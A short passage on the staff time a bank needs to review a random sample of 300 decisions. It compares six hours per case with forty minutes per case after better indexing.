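The working time per case also limits how many decisions the bank can sample. At six hours a case, 300 random decisions would take 1,800 hours, about a year's work for one person. If better indexing cut the time to 40 minutes a case, the same sample would take 200 hours, and the bank could repeat it every quarter.
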